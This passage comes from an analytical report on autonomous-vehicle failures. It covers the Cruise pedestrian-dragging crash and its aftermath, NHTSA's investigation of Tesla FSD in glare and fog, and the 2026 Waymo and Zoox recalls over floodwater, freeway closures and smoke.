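The taxi was 6.55 metres away at the deadline, so the remaining 1.8 metres imply a lag of about 0.2 seconds before the brakes took effect. That lag also fits the actual command, after which the taxi braked for only a few hundredths of a second before contact. With the same lag and deceleration, a command half a second before contact would have cut the impact speed from 18.6 mph to 13 or 14 mph and the impact energy by nearly half.

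### Whether it should have slowed down earlier

Koopman also argues that the taxi should have responded to the danger before the Nissan hit anyone. While the woman was in the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up by 8 mph in 2.6 seconds. He thinks this may have broken a California rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must slow down. The text he quotes also allows "any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian, so the violation is arguable. His broader point doesn't depend on a violation, because the woman had stopped in a traffic lane in front of the Nissan, which was not braking, and even without a collision she might have run back across the taxi's path.

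The taxi needed only to treat a likely collision a few feet away as a reason for caution, which it could have done without predicting that the Nissan would throw the pedestrian into the next lane. Cruise employees considered it unrealistic to expect a car to foresee this crash, and one called the idea an "insane hypothetical". They have a point if foreseeing the crash means predicting where she would be thrown.

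A small change would probably have been enough. Suppose the taxi had stopped accelerating when she paused in the Nissan's lane and held its speed at 15 mph. Interpolating between the recorded speeds, it would have been about 3.6 metres further back when she landed, or roughly 10 metres from the point of contact. If it had then taken the same 0.53 seconds to command braking, it would have needed about 8 metres to stop:

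- 3.6 metres before the command
- 1.5 metres while the brakes took hold
- 3.1 metres of braking.

The car would have stopped about 2 metres short of her. This assumes the software would have reacted just as quickly to an object further away, which is uncertain because it braked only when a collision was imminent. Slowing down whenever a pedestrian stands in the next lane would make driving slow in a busy city, but it is much less likely to cause a rear-end crash than the needless emergency stops that worried Uber.

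### Whether it should have waited for a human

Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, could connect to a car's cameras and microphones after a crash. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already dragging the woman. If the taxi had waited a little over three seconds after its first stop, one of them could have looked through its cameras before it moved again.

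Koopman thinks the car should have waited. Its recent data showed a pedestrian who had probably been hit a few feet away and had then disappeared from its tracking. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because the public had criticized it earlier when its stranded cars blocked traffic.

Remote staff might not have understood the situation at once. One of them later recalled hearing bumps and seeing the woman flung onto the taxi's hood, which conflicts with Exponent's account that she was already lying in the road. Yet Cruise's incident team, using information from the remote staff, first rated the crash as minor and did not raise it to the most serious category until two hours after the crash. Koopman found no sign that Cruise called the emergency services, who learned of the crash from a bystander.

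Waiting would have helped even if the remote staff had been slow, as long as the taxi stayed still until they answered. Emergency responders reached the scene within about eight minutes and asked the staff to keep the taxi where it was. A car required to wait for an answer would block a lane, sometimes in the path of an ambulance or fire engine, but a human could still order it to move once someone had checked underneath it.

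Koopman believes that Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early, and that a safety driver in the taxi could have prevented the dragging. The Tempe crash showed that a person in the driver's seat may not be watching the road. But even a distracted driver would probably notice the car running over someone, so a safety driver seems more likely to have prevented the dragging than the first impact.

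### The recall and the end of Cruise's taxi service

At 3:45 the next morning, Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues in a group chat that the taxi had driven on after stopping, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew by the time the company briefed regulators that day. Safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had improved the detection of pedestrians, including those under a car. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and his chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event.

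At the first briefings for NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise staff played or tried to play a video of the whole crash over a faulty internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. The company also kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after impact, although senior communications staff knew this was wrong. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, though it interviewed only Cruise's employees and contractors. Smith wrote that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional.

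The DMV, which learned of the second movement from another government agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. In November, the company recalled the software on 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over when it should stay put, particularly after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise said its update would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October. It installed the update on its supervised test cars first, according to a company statement in Autonomous Vehicle International. The recall covered only the response to a collision, not the lost track or the failure to slow down beforehand.

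Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not be sanctioned for withholding information, and the company offered $75,000 to settle.

In September 2024, NHTSA announced a consent order, a binding settlement, with Cruise over incomplete crash reports, two of which left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). It also had to file regular reports on its operations and meet NHTSA officials every quarter (Insurance Journal, 2024, *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident*). That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence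 a federal investigation, an admission in some tension with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's driverless taxis and move the work to driver assistance for its own cars.

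## Tesla in glare, fog and dust: a system that did not notice it could not see

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. FSD relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. When low sun, fog or dust blinds the cameras, separate software called the degradation detection system should recognise the problem and warn the driver.

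NHTSA has been investigating FSD in poor visibility since October 2024. It has counted nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation is unfinished, and NHTSA has not established the defect it alleges.

### What the camera loses

Fog droplets scatter light. Some of the light from a vehicle ahead never reaches the camera, while daylight from all around scatters into the lens, so the vehicle fades into the grey. In uniform fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance:

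C(d) = C₀·e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast at close range, d the distance and β the density of the fog. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, or about 3/β. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a vehicle 50 metres ahead keeps 22 percent of its contrast, and one 80 metres ahead keeps 9 percent. Software can stretch the contrast afterwards, but this amplifies the camera's noise too.

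Dust has a similar effect, but it often comes in clouds, so a gust of wind can hide a vehicle within a second on a road that was clear until then.

When the sun is low and straight ahead, glare pushes some pixels to their maximum value, so a white van and the bright sky behind it appear the same white. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the windscreen, adding a veil of light to the rest of the image. If the veil is four times as bright as the scene, only a fifth of the contrast is left. A shorter exposure preserves detail in the bright areas but can make a dark car in the shadows too dark to see.

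A learned detector scores each possible object in the image and keeps those that score above a threshold. As a vehicle's outline fades, its score drops, and once the score is below the threshold, the detector drops the vehicle from its list of objects. The planner then treats the lane as empty. Newer, end-to-end versions of FSD may not keep such a list, but the network still has to find the vehicle in the same faded pixels.

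The detector's confidence scores are a poor guide to whether it is failing. It gives no score to a vehicle it misses, and its scores for the objects it does find may stay high while its accuracy falls. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on pictures with added fog, blur and other distortions. As the distortions grew stronger, accuracy fell and confidence matched accuracy less closely. The tests used still images rather than driving scenes, so the results show that the problem exists but not how large it is in a car.

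### What a visibility monitor has to do

A degradation detector is a runtime monitor, a check that runs alongside the driving software. It has to check the quality of the image as well as the list of detected objects. Useful signs of degradation include lane markings that fade out too close to the car and large patches of saturated pixels. The monitor also needs an estimate of how far ahead the cameras can still detect a vehicle, since that distance determines how fast the car can safely go.

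The warning has to come early because the driver needs time to respond. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 64 metres to stop. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the middle of Exponent's range in the Cruise case, the car travels another 75 metres before braking, for a total of 139 metres. If the cameras can detect a vehicle only 60 metres ahead, an alert triggered by that detection comes far too late, so the monitor has to respond to the fog itself.

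By the same formula, a driver with that reaction time could stop within 60 metres only from a speed of about 16 m/s (37 mph) or less. Software that started braking after half a second could stop within that distance from almost 26 m/s (57 mph). In fog, a system that depends on a human to brake therefore has to warn the human well before the danger or drive much more slowly than one that can brake for itself.

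Drivers can see fog and low sun, and a Level 2 driver is responsible for reacting to them, but they can't see what the camera records. Someone with sunglasses and a lowered visor may have a good view of the road while the camera behind the windscreen is saturated. If the car keeps steering smoothly, the driver has little reason to suspect a problem.

Early warnings also bring false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that visibility becomes dangerous on one trip in a thousand, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of those cases but also goes off on 1 percent of ordinary trips. Only about one alert in twelve would be justified, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the alerts. A stricter threshold might reduce false alarms to 0.1 percent of ordinary trips but miss 40 percent of dangerous ones. More than a third of the alerts would then be justified.

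### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), listed four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged, due to conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* on the website CarComplaints.com. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

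On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the evaluation and replaced it with an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that often comes just before a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the new case. The estimated number of vehicles had risen to 3,203,754, with newer model years included. The number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death, and NHTSA planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

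NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar surroundings where FSD again did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and the monitor meant to back it up therefore failed in the same crashes, which is likely when both depend on the same cameras.

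In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026, it described a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The newer wording fits a driver-assistance system, in which a human is supposed to take over, but it is narrower. Tesla could in principle satisfy it with a better warning, without making the car any better at detecting vehicles in fog.

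Tesla had already begun developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA. NHTSA's closing summary of the first evaluation refers to updates made in response to known crashes, and the timing suggests that this update was one of them.

Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That doesn't mean it would have prevented them, because an earlier alert can still come too late. Tesla's conclusion also implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

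NHTSA can't work out how often FSD fails in fog from nine crashes among more than three million vehicles. It would also need to know how far the cars had driven in fog, and it believes that limits in Tesla's crash data may have led to under-reporting. But the same sequence occurred in more than one of the crashes, which is enough reason to look for a common cause.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

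On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns "direct photon counting", which Tesla presented on an earnings call in April 2025. According to NHTSA's closing summary, Tesla claimed this capability eliminates camera degradation from glare.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the network works from raw sensor readings and skips the processing that turns them into an ordinary picture. This could plausibly help, because that processing discards small differences in brightness. But using raw readings can't recover detail from a saturated pixel or remove fog between the camera and a vehicle.

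NHTSA asks how much the capability reduces or eliminates problems such as glare, which cars and software versions have it, and what tests Tesla ran in poor visibility. It also wants internal communications from the capability's development. For each crash, Tesla must say whether the car had the capability and whether it would have helped. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds because of photon counting. If Tesla made the monitor less sensitive because it trusted the new images, and those images turned out worse than expected, drivers would get fewer warnings when they needed them.

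NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted during the first evaluation. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras. It wants the related emails and meeting notes, the test records, the origin of the data and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes. The document is not public, and its title doesn't show what Tesla's engineers tested or concluded, though it sounds damaging for a company that gave up radar.

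In several other requests, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. Together with the driver's reaction time, these intervals would show whether the driver could take over in time at a given speed.

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Electrek (2026), a trade news site, describes this as softening a warning to drivers that the system can't see. Tesla may have had a defensible reason, such as too many false alarms, and NHTSA has asked for its reasons and any studies behind the change. But a driver who isn't looking at the screen is more likely to miss a silent yellow message.

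NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. It therefore asks Tesla whether 15 public statements and advertisements are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website states, in smaller print, that FSD requires active supervision.

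During the first evaluation, NHTSA also raised concerns about a function that could encourage drowsy drivers to switch FSD on. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, and the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on or that poor visibility played a part.

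Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us", according to *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The answers on warning times, sensor range and the change of alert were still due in August. By late November 2026, neither an answer nor a recall had become public. Tesla's replies may not be published, since it claimed confidentiality for the whole of an earlier response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

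Meanwhile, Tesla began releasing version 15 of the software to a first group of drivers on 21 November 2026. It handles speed better in bad weather, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla also made its monitoring of the driver's attention less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles. That choice seems strange, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to react at higher speeds.

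### The argument for cameras alone

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR, so radar was turned off." SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, compares the strength of useful information with that of random disturbance. Musk added that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the "only way to achieve generalized solution to self-driving".

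The point about noise has merit. Conventional car radar measures distance and speed well but is poor at separating objects that are close together, and a metal sign or bridge can look like an obstacle in the lane. When the radar and cameras disagree, the software has to choose between them, and like Uber's, it can choose wrongly. If a company's cameras are right nearly all the time, adding radar can lead to more needless braking.

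Musk's argument concerns average performance, but the nine crashes happened in conditions where cameras perform worst. A radar that adds noise on a clear day may be the only sensor that detects a stopped car in fog. To benefit from the radar, the software has to recognise that the camera images have degraded and give the radar more weight, so a car with both cameras and radar also needs a degradation detector.

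The comparison with human eyes shows that driving by sight is possible, but not that it is safe in thick fog. People crash in fog and glare too, and careful drivers slow down when they can't see far enough. A camera-only car could do the same if it can detect how far its cameras can see, so Musk's argument depends on the monitor that NHTSA is investigating.

### Radar and lidar in the same fog

Jalopnik writes that these conditions have little effect on radar or lidar, which is largely correct for radar in fog. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, and they pass through with little loss. Fog affects lidar more, because lidar's light scatters off the droplets much as visible light does and has to cross the fog twice. The table gives rough calculated values for fog with 100 metres of visibility, compared with clear air.

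| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Camera contrast left | Lidar signal left | Radar signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47% | 22% | Over 95% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% | Over 95% |
| 80 m | 9% | 0.8% | Over 95% |

A lidar receiver can pick up very faint pulses and may detect a vehicle that a camera misses, so the columns aren't a ranking. Fog reflects some of the laser light straight back, which can produce false points close to the car. In low sun, lidar has a clearer advantage over a camera because it supplies its own light and filters out most other wavelengths. Smoke causes similar trouble for cameras and lidar, including on driverless taxis, which have no driver to warn.

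A public demonstration from March 2025 supports the same conclusion. Mark Rober, an engineer who makes popular science videos, drove a Tesla towards a child-sized dummy using Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. The car stopped when bright lights shone at it, but hit the dummy in artificial fog and in heavy sprayed water. A car with lidar stopped in all three conditions. This is weak evidence about FSD, because Rober used different software and made only a few runs, and the lidar manufacturer Luminar provided the car with lidar.

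Tesla may hold better data. NHTSA asks for the role of each sensor in every version of the system from 2020 to 2026, which includes the years with radar. It also asks how far away each sensor can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately the sensor measures their speed. NHTSA separately asks about any tests in poor visibility before and after the 2021 change. If Tesla ran such tests, they would allow a direct comparison of its cars with and without radar.

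Two earlier crashes in Florida show that having radar is not enough. In May 2016, near Williston, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph under a semitrailer that was crossing the highway. In March 2019, in Delray Beach, a Model 3 on Autopilot did the same at about 69 mph. Both drivers died. Both cars had forward radar as well as cameras, but neither braked or gave a warning. According to the NTSB's reports, Tesla had not designed the Williston car's system to identify a truck crossing its path, and the system in Delray Beach did not consistently detect and track the truck. The NTSB blamed both crashes on the truck drivers' failure to yield and the Tesla drivers' inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also faulted Tesla for a design that let drivers stop paying attention.

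A truck crossing the road can look like a bridge or an overhead sign to radar, because its own motion barely takes it towards or away from the car. The software has to ignore bridges and signs to avoid braking for nothing, so it may ignore the truck too. Radar would more plausibly have helped in crashes where FSD lost a vehicle ahead in fog or dust, but only if Tesla's software had acted on a radar signal that the cameras didn't confirm.

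Adding radar now would be difficult. Jalopnik points out that a recall could in theory make Tesla reactivate the radar in older cars, but cars built without it would probably get another software update. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether it intends to file a safety recall for each change related to the alleged defect and, if not, what its technical or legal reasons are.

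## Floodwater, smoke and closed roads, 2026: misjudging whether a road can be driven

Unlike a driver-assistance system, a driverless taxi must decide whether the road ahead is fit to drive on, and detecting objects is only part of that decision. A flooded dip or a freeway lane closed for roadworks may contain nothing to hit, so software that detects only obstacles will treat it as an empty lane.

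In 2026, Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox recalled their robotaxi software because cars had driven into places they should have avoided. Waymo filed recalls over floodwater and closed freeways, and Zoox filed one over smoke. In a US recall, the company writes the report and NHTSA publishes it. Both companies left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so the best evidence of what went wrong is in their descriptions of the defects and their chronologies. They also reported that 100 percent of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because every car ran the affected software. The size of a recall therefore reflects the size of the fleet, not how often the cars made the mistake.

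### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* reports that the flood swept the car away, the second such incident in the city within a month. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

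According to Waymo, on higher-speed roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross, so perception worked at least partly. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), shortens this to software that may let the car slow and then drive into standing water. Leaving out the detection matters for the repair, because better detection alone won't help a car whose planner responds to a possible flood by driving on slowly.

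Slowing down is sensible near most hazards, and in shallow water it reduces the risk that the tyres lose contact with the road. In deep water, though, the car can float or stall at any speed.

| Response | If the water is shallow | If the water is deep |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | Risk of skidding | The car floats or stalls |
| Slow down and drive in | Safe | The car floats or stalls |
| Stop before the water | Needless delay, blocked lane | Safe |

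Slowing down and driving in is the best response to a puddle, but it does almost nothing to protect a car in a flood. The car should have slowed down, ready to stop, and then stopped unless it could confirm that the water was shallow.

The word "potentially" could also mean that the software gave deep water a very low probability. In that case, the planner's response may have been reasonable given a bad estimate, and the failure would be partly one of judgement. Waymo has not published the estimate, but the reasoning about false alarms in the Tempe case applies here too. If losing a car to a flood is a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop even when the chance of deep water is only about 1 percent. The software had already flagged the water as possibly impassable, so its estimate was probably above that threshold, and a wrong decision seems the better explanation.

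Waymo had reasons not to make its cars stop at every sheet of water. Most streets have puddles after a storm, and a car that stops on a 40 mph road may be hit from behind. That risk might explain why the defect is limited to faster roads, though Waymo doesn't say so. The Dallas Observer article *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that the car entered the water at roughly 40 mph, but in the filing, 40 mph is the speed limit.

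### Why the depth of water is hard to judge

A few more centimetres of water can turn a passable road into one where the car is lost. If a car weighs 2,000 kilograms, is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and has its underside 15 centimetres above the road, each centimetre of water above the underside displaces about 81 litres and so supports 81 kilograms of the car's weight. Water 30 centimetres deep supports about 60 percent of the weight, and at 40 centimetres the car floats until water leaks in. A current can push the car off the road before it floats.

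The car's cameras are a poor guide to depth because they look at the water from a shallow angle, at which it acts as a mirror. For a camera 2 metres above the road, smooth water reflects these shares of the light:

| Distance to the water | Light reflected at the surface |
|---|---|
| 60 m | About 80% |
| 30 m | About 65% |
| 10 m | About 30% |

From 30 metres away, a camera's image of water on the road is mostly reflected sky and buildings, so a thin film and a deep flood can look the same. At 10 metres, more of the road shows through if the water is clear, but floodwater is usually muddy.

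Slowing down could have given the car a better view before it had to decide whether to stop. With a half-second delay and a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car travelling at 40 mph needs about 32 metres to stop, so it must decide while most of what it sees is reflection. At 20 mph it needs only about 10 metres.

Lidar has a similar problem. Smooth water reflects most of a laser pulse away from the car, leaving a gap in the point cloud. Sometimes the pulse hits an object beyond the water and returns by the same route, so the software places a false point below the road. Rough or muddy water sends back more light, but mainly from its surface. Radar waves don't reach the road through deep water either. At best, the sensors can measure the height of the water's surface, but calculating the depth also requires the height of the road underneath.

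A car with an accurate map of the road's height can work out the depth indirectly. Standing water is level, and at its edge the surface is exactly as high as the road. If the road slopes down from there at a steady gradient s, the depth at a distance x beyond the edge is

h = s·x

A car could estimate the depth of floodwater from the road's slope and the distance from the water's edge. On a 2 percent downward slope, the water is 40 centimetres deep 20 metres from the edge. The estimate will be wrong if the car misplaces the edge, or if the water is flowing downhill or has washed away part of the road. Human drivers rely on cruder clues, such as how far the water reaches up a kerb or another car's wheels. Waymo has not said which method its cars use.

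### Closed freeways in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo's closed-freeway recall covers 3,871 vehicles. In the July version of the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company lists 13 cases of cars entering construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, Arizona, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. This was a failure of perception, but the closures were planned, so in principle Waymo could have put them on the cars' maps beforehand.

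On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It doesn't say which cause applies to which car.

Cones are easy to misread because they don't physically block a lane. Federal guidance allows gaps of up to 130 feet (40 metres) between them along a closed lane on a 65 mph road. Software may detect every cone and still find room to drive between two of them, so it has to recognise that the row means the lane is closed.

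The two causes can also be hard to separate. Waymo has not described its planner in this detail, but a common method is to give every possible path a penalty for each risk and choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose staying in the open lane carries a penalty H because of a nearby hazard, such as a truck drifting towards the car. Entering a closed lane carries a penalty C, and the software puts the probability that the lane is closed at q. Ignoring other risks, the planner will enter the lane when

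q·C < H

With H at 8 and C at 50 (invented numbers), the car enters the lane whenever q is below 16 percent. If the engineers had set C at only 5, it would enter even if q, the probability it assigns to the lane being closed, were 100 percent. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases, but the first is a perception failure and the second is a wrong ranking of hazards.

Once in the closed lane, the cars could continue at speed. An empty lane can appear suitable for fast driving if the software hasn't registered that it is closed. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May, described signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that the car "sped up", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and pulled into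 a residential neighbourhood.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, so several can enter one confusing closure before anyone intervenes. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries the day after five of them occurred, and met about the Bay Area entries the day after they happened.

### Smoke at a fire scene

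The Zoox case comes closest to a simple failure to detect. On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene not yet marked with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and first responders placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries and recalled the software on 105 vehicles.

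Zoox writes that the software may not "detect and respond to" heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. As a result, NHTSA writes in *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), the car may enter an area of low visibility. The hard braking suggests the software detected something only at short range, but Zoox does not say what.

Smoke can hide fire engines and firefighters, so the car may have to treat smoke as a reason to stop. This is difficult because smoke, exhaust and steam can produce false lidar points, as fog can, and engineers filter those points out to avoid needless braking. If the filter removes too much, the software may treat thick smoke as open road.

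Driving slowly reduces the danger in smoke, as it does in fog, but not in a flood. At a fire scene, though, even a slow robotaxi can get in the way of emergency services, so it should stay out.

Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind, but its fleet is so small that this is weak evidence of how often such events would happen in a larger one. Other companies' robotaxis have had similar trouble. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers that the agency had documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

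### Keeping the cars away from the problem

Rewriting and testing driving software takes weeks or months, but a company that operates its own fleet can restrict where its cars drive in a matter of hours. In each of the three recalls, the company first relied on such restrictions, which narrow the operational design domain.

| Recall | Interim restriction | Software fix |
|---|---|---|
| Floodwater (26E026) | Weather limits and map changes, from 20 April | Not yet described in the May filing |
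| Closed freeways (26E035) | Limits on freeway driving | Better recognition of construction zones, higher priority for avoiding them, lower speed when the car may be inside one |
| Smoke (26E044) | Stronger measures to keep cars away from active fires | Better detection of heavy smoke and response to it |

A restriction works without improving perception, because a car that stays off the freeway never has to interpret a row of cones there. But the company has to know in advance where the danger will be. Freeways are marked on every map, so a ban on them is easy to enforce. Floods are less predictable, because a forecast covers a whole area while the water collects in particular dips. A fire can start anywhere, so the company needs prompt information from emergency services or its own cars.

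The weather limits and maps did not keep Waymo's cars out of floods. Waymo had applied these restrictions to all affected cars by the end of 20 April, but in May, videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. The company then suspended service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer, which cited the New York Times. It had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service. The reports don't specify the type of road in Atlanta or whether the cars detected the water, so it is unclear whether the San Antonio defect recurred.

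Waymo had already suspended service in San Antonio after the April flood. A news report quoted in the Off the Kuff blog post *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes* calls this Waymo's longest shutdown. By mid-May, the cars there were driving again but not yet carrying passengers. Also in May, Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because of the construction zones.

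Restrictions like these are a reasonable emergency measure, and they mainly burden the company and its passengers. They are less convincing as a permanent solution, because a car caught in a sudden storm still has to recognise deep water and stop. NHTSA did not accept them as the final remedy, and on 11 May it noted that Waymo had not supplied one and required an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have published a final remedy by the end of November 2026.

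### The software fixes and the return to the freeway

On 15 July, less than four weeks after the fire, Zoox released its updated software to all affected cars in use on public roads. It describes the update only as an improvement to an existing ability to detect and respond to smoke, and gives no test results.

Waymo was also vague at first. In the June version of its closed-freeway filing, which NHTSA published before the remedy was ready, it promised software to help cars avoid construction zones and detect when they were inside one. The July version is more specific, and its changes address both causes Waymo had named. In the inequality above, better recognition raises q when a lane really is closed, and a higher priority for construction zones raises C. The lower speed is a safeguard in case both fail and the car enters anyway. Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles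 around construction zones and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered one.

Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Its cars still entered closed lanes in eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and in another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. There were no collisions or injuries. The three on 9 November are probably the ones the California DMV describes, in which robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate November incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

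The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, noting that the new incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrective action. Engadget reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all its US markets. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles.

The 11 new incidents show that the June software did not solve the problem, but they do not show whether it helped. Judging that would require the number of closures the cars met before and after the update, and Waymo's service area was growing in the meantime. The June recall also covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system, while the November recall covers the sixth as well. Some of the new incidents may have had causes that the update was not meant to address. Roadworks are a routine part of freeway driving,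 although Waymo attributes the new recall to "unusual circumstances", according to the Reuters report *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times.

At the end of November, Waymo was still working on the remedy for the new recall and relying on the freeway ban in the meantime. The DMV will review the California ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

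## Stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026: a wrong answer from software or from a human

A stopped school bus can close an empty lane, as a row of cones can. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side of the bus while children get on or off. By mid-January 2026, school districts in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, had together counted 30 cases of Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passing stopped school buses.

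Waymo attributes at least some of the 2025 cases to something other than a failure to recognise the buses or their signals. In one 2026 case, the car sent a query to a human, who gave the wrong answer.

### What the car has to get right

The software first has to classify the vehicle as a school bus and work out whether it is signalling. A single camera image can catch a flashing lamp between flashes, so the software has to combine images over a second or so. It also has to apply the local law. Texas, for example, exempts drivers on the far side of a divided road from stopping, so the software has to determine whether a median separates the car from the bus.

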